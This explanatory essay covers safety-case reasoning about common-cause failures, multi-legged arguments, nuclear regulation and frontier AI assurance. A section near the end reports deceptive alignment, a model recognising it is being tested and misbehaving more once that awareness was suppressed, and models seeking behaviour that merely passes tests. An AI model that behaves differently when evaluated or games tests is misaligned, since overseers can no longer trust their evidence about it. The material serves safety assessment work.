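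Another form of dependence remains, because assessors do not know p_A or p_B. If they see A fail in testing, they may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident in B as well. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the requirements are right. If the requirements are right, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001. If the requirements are wrong, p_A is 0.01 and p_B is 0.5. The weighted averages are about 0.0011 and 0.051, and their product is 0.000055. But the assessor needs the weighted average of the products, which is 0.0005, nine times as high.

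Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something defeats both channels, and assuming that the system then always fails. The bound becomes roughly

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. With C = 10^−5, P_A = 10^−3 and P_B = 10^−2, the total is 2 × 10^−5. If both channels improved to 10^−4, their product would fall to 10^−8, but the total would still be just over 10^−5. Common causes therefore limit the claim.

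*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers an alternative that does not require C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^−4, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10^−4, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^−8. The assessor multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, 5% and 10%, and the result holds however the doubts are related.

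A monitor qualifies as channel B only if someone could credibly claim that it is perfect. The image detector that Chakraborty and colleagues trained for a taxiing aircraft does not qualify, because it is known to miss some dangerous images. A short program that compares the aircraft's satellite-derived position with a map of the taxiway might be a better candidate, as long as engineers account separately for receiver failures.

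A February 2005 incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe shows how badly designed connections can defeat a backup. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps. The one that seemed healthier was in charge, but a fault stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the faults to a single mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health.

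### When a second leg lowers confidence

Adding a second shutdown system, like the one at Sizewell B, cannot make a reactor less likely to shut down when it should. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked whether adding a second argument can ever reduce confidence in a safety claim.

In one model of a two-legged safety argument, an expert wants to know whether a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a successful proof. The tests depend on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is correct, and the proof depends on a specification. A team that misunderstands the requirements may get both the oracle and the specification wrong, so the expert's doubts about the two are linked.

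In a favourable example, either leg alone left a probability of 0.12 that the claim was false, and the two together reduced it to 0.045. Multiplying the two probabilities would have given 0.014. In another example, the correlation between a correct specification and a correct oracle was about 0.38. The proof alone left a probability of 0.12 that the claim was false, the tests alone left 0.074, and both together left 0.062, so the proof added little to the tests.

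Littlewood and Wright also found beliefs under which good news made the expert less confident:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful proof | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

On its own, the proof raised the expert's confidence. Added to the tests, it made the remaining doubt almost ninety times as large.

A successful proof can be a sign of a bad specification. In Littlewood and Wright's analysis, the expert thought there was only about a 1% chance that the system was perfect, and an imperfect system would almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. They assumed, pessimistically, that any system would pass against an incorrect one. Success was therefore much more likely if the specification was wrong, so a successful proof raised the probability that it was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification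 was wrong, the test oracle would almost certainly be wrong too, so the tests became weaker evidence.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of these beliefs seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem. They looked for the opposite case, in which successful tests lower the confidence gained from a proof, and found none. Still, the reasoning behind their example is sensible, because an engineer whose complicated program passes verification on the first attempt has good reason to reread the specification.

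The third premise is therefore true in many cases but not guaranteed.

### What a second leg costs

Suppose one design in ten is unsafe, and wrongly accepting an unsafe one costs £100 million. A leg that lowers the chance of accepting an unsafe design from 0.05 to 0.017 is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.033 × £100 million, or about £330,000. If the legs' errors were independent, it would be worth £475,000.

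This calculation leaves out the safe designs that a second leg wrongly rejects. If each leg rejects 10% of safe designs and a design has to pass both, between 10% and 20% of safe designs will be rejected. Extra protections have a similar drawback. At Sizewell B, either channel can shut down the reactor, so either can also shut it down unnecessarily. A second monitor on a taxiing aircraft would cause more unnecessary stops.

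Littlewood and Wright also ask whether a fixed budget is better divided between a proof and tests or spent entirely on more tests. They have no general answer, and the balance is changing because AI has made programs and proofs much cheaper. Some evidence is no easier to collect than before; for example, a team that needs photographs of a taxiway in low winter sun still has to wait for winter.

### How the British nuclear regulator combines evidence

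The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the safety case for any computer-based protection system to have two legs. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, describes one leg, "production excellence", as covering how the developers made the system. The developers must follow current standards, manage quality and test every function. People who did not write the specification or the design must do some of this testing.

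In the other leg, "independent confidence-building", a team independent of the suppliers thoroughly examines the final software, preferably with different techniques. The team also checks the design process and the developers' tests.

The legs can affect each other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, that also casts doubt on the quality of the production process, because the faults are evidence about how many others the developers missed. The legs can also overlap, since statistical testing may contribute to either. A plant that used the same test results for both would have less separate evidence than it appears to have.

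Even with both legs, ONR still treats 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the limit for a single computer-based safety system. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of these uses a computer, another should not. A hard-wired system cannot contain a programming mistake, so it is a more direct answer than a second program to the problem that Knight and Leveson found.

The guide also warns inspectors about combining small claims. Four minor systems that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 10,000 times only if their failures were independent. ONR therefore limits the combined credit for such systems in any one sequence of events to about one in ten, the same as for a single system.

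### Recording doubts and counter-evidence

Regulators can require separate legs, but someone still has to search for whatever might defeat them. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this search part of the safety case. In their 2022 report *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, they argue that no single number can express how much confidence a case deserves, and they recommend judging that confidence from three perspectives.

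The positive perspective asks whether the evidence and reasoning justify the claim. Each step should be logically valid, so that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is. Evidence has to do more than agree with the claim, because it might be just as likely if the claim were false. One way to measure its weight is the ratio

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Suppose a heat map highlights the centreline for 95% of good taxiing networks and 80% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the map is weak evidence that a network is good, however convincing it looks. If 90% of good networks and 10% of bad ones pass a test in low winter sun, passing has a likelihood ratio of 9 and is much stronger evidence.

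The negative perspective concerns defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. Authors look for them to counter their own tendency to notice only supporting evidence. They record each defeater with its answer so that reviewers can see which doubts the authors considered. A defeater can have defeaters of its own. For example, the objection that the tests contained no shadows is defeated if the aircraft taxis only under cloud, but that answer fails if the forecast is unreliable.

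The remaining perspective covers residual doubts. Some defeaters have no complete answer, so the safety case's authors must decide whether the risk is acceptable and record that decision. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can confirm that a case meets this standard, but aiming for it encourages people to look for such information.

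A written safety case must also stay accurate when the system changes. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that traces each claim to the engineering documents it depends on, so that when a document changes, the tool can show which claims need review.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar link to runtime monitors. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. If a monitor detected a false assumption, or confidence in a claim fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the software would mark the claim as reopened. Engineers would then estimate the cost of replacing the evidence. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built the part that updates the case when certain proof results change, but the runtime part is still only planned.

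### Safety cases for advanced AI

A safety case often ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as "deploying this system poses no unacceptable risk." In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that the evidence about advanced AI often does not support such a definite claim, so developers also need to state how confident they are.

Behavioural tests and interpretability seem to complement each other in a safety case. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural methods, such as having people try to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide different aims. Examining the model's internals might reveal such deception, while behavioural tests can reveal problems in parts of the model that nobody has examined.

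In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, mainly Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. The company did not consider these points sufficient on their own, so it also examined specific ways sabotage could happen. It concluded that the risk of the model's actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible.

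An internal team and the independent evaluator METR reviewed the report. Both agreed with its assessment of the overall risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Their agreement is reassuring, but reviewers who rely largely on a developer's own tests may share the developer's blind spots.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a clearer example of interpretability supporting behavioural tests. The model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. This is a potential common cause of failure for all the behavioural evidence, because a model that recognises tests could pass them all and behave differently in use. Anthropic's researchers therefore suppressed internal representations that seemed related to recognising a test and repeated some of the tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, which suggests that some of the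 earlier good results depended on the model recognising the tests.

Here the interpretability work was useful because it addressed a specific weakness of the behavioural tests. But it had a similar weakness, since the researchers could suppress only the representations they had found. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that the low rate of deception in its tests was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

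Many researchers accept that no single method of making AI safe is reliable and hope that several layers of protection will be. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which of seven possible failure conditions would defeat each of seven alignment methods. If all seven methods failed under the same conditions, using them together would be no safer than using one.

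This kind of comparison is based on argument rather than measured failure rates, so it cannot supply the correlation in the formula above, but it can still help developers choose between methods. A method that works even if a model is deceptive may add more protection than a better-performing one that deception would defeat. A further concern in the Lean case is that a capable model trying to pass would look for behaviour that satisfied all the tests at once.

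### A safety case for the taxiing aircraft

A short safety case for the taxiing aircraft could begin with the claim that, without a pilot steering, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. The claim would cover two listed taxiways at one named airport, in daylight, on a dry surface and at speeds up to 5 metres per second. Four lines of argument would support it.

| Leg | What it supports | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
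|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the controller | If the network's estimates meet a stated condition, the aircraft stays on the taxiway | The aircraft moves as the equations predict | A slipping tyre or a delayed steering command |
| Perception tests | The network's estimates nearly always meet the condition | The test images represent those at this airport | A common kind of shadow that is missing from the tests |
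| Interpretability findings | The estimates depend on the centreline and not on other markings | The explanations also apply to images that nobody examined | An image in which the network follows a side marking |
| Monitor with fallback | The aircraft brakes in time if the estimates go wrong | The monitor detects errors early enough | A perception error that raises no alarm |

The table makes the case look stronger than it is, because the four methods provide only two separate routes to the claim. The proof applies only if the network's estimates are good enough, which the perception tests are meant to show. The argument needs both, and the aircraft may leave the taxiway if either fails. The interpretability findings strengthen one of the two, and only the monitor offers a second route to safety.

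To illustrate how the routes combine, suppose the motion equations fail in 1 of 1,000 runs and the network's estimates fail in 5 of 1,000. The chain then fails in at most 6 of 1,000 runs. If the monitor and brakes also fail in 1% of those runs, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in at most 6 of 100,000 runs, which satisfies the claim.

But if the company photographed the airport only in summer, the perception tests would contain no long winter shadows. The interpretability researchers would have examined the same images, and a camera-based monitor would have learned from them too. This one gap in the data would undermine three of the four legs, and therefore the condition that the proof requires.

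Suppose there is a 1% chance that the images have such a gap. If they do, the network fails in 10% of runs and the monitor misses half of these failures, so the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 5% of runs. This possibility adds 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000, to the expected rate. The total is almost six times the limit in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

A fifth leg based on the same photographs would hardly help. The company could instead give the monitor a satellite receiver, so that it no longer depended on images. If the new monitor missed 1% of the network's failures even in winter light, the gap would add 1 in 100,000, and the total would be about 7 in 100,000. Engineers would then have to look for anything that could disturb the camera and the receiver together, such as a power fault.

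The company could also test for the gap directly. If the gap exists and the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 5% of runs, about 60 supervised runs spread over a year would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Demonstrating the whole claim would take 30,000 runs. In the safety case, the authors would list "the images do not represent winter light" as a defeater and leave it open until the test results were in. If the airport later repainted its markings, they would have to reopen the claim.
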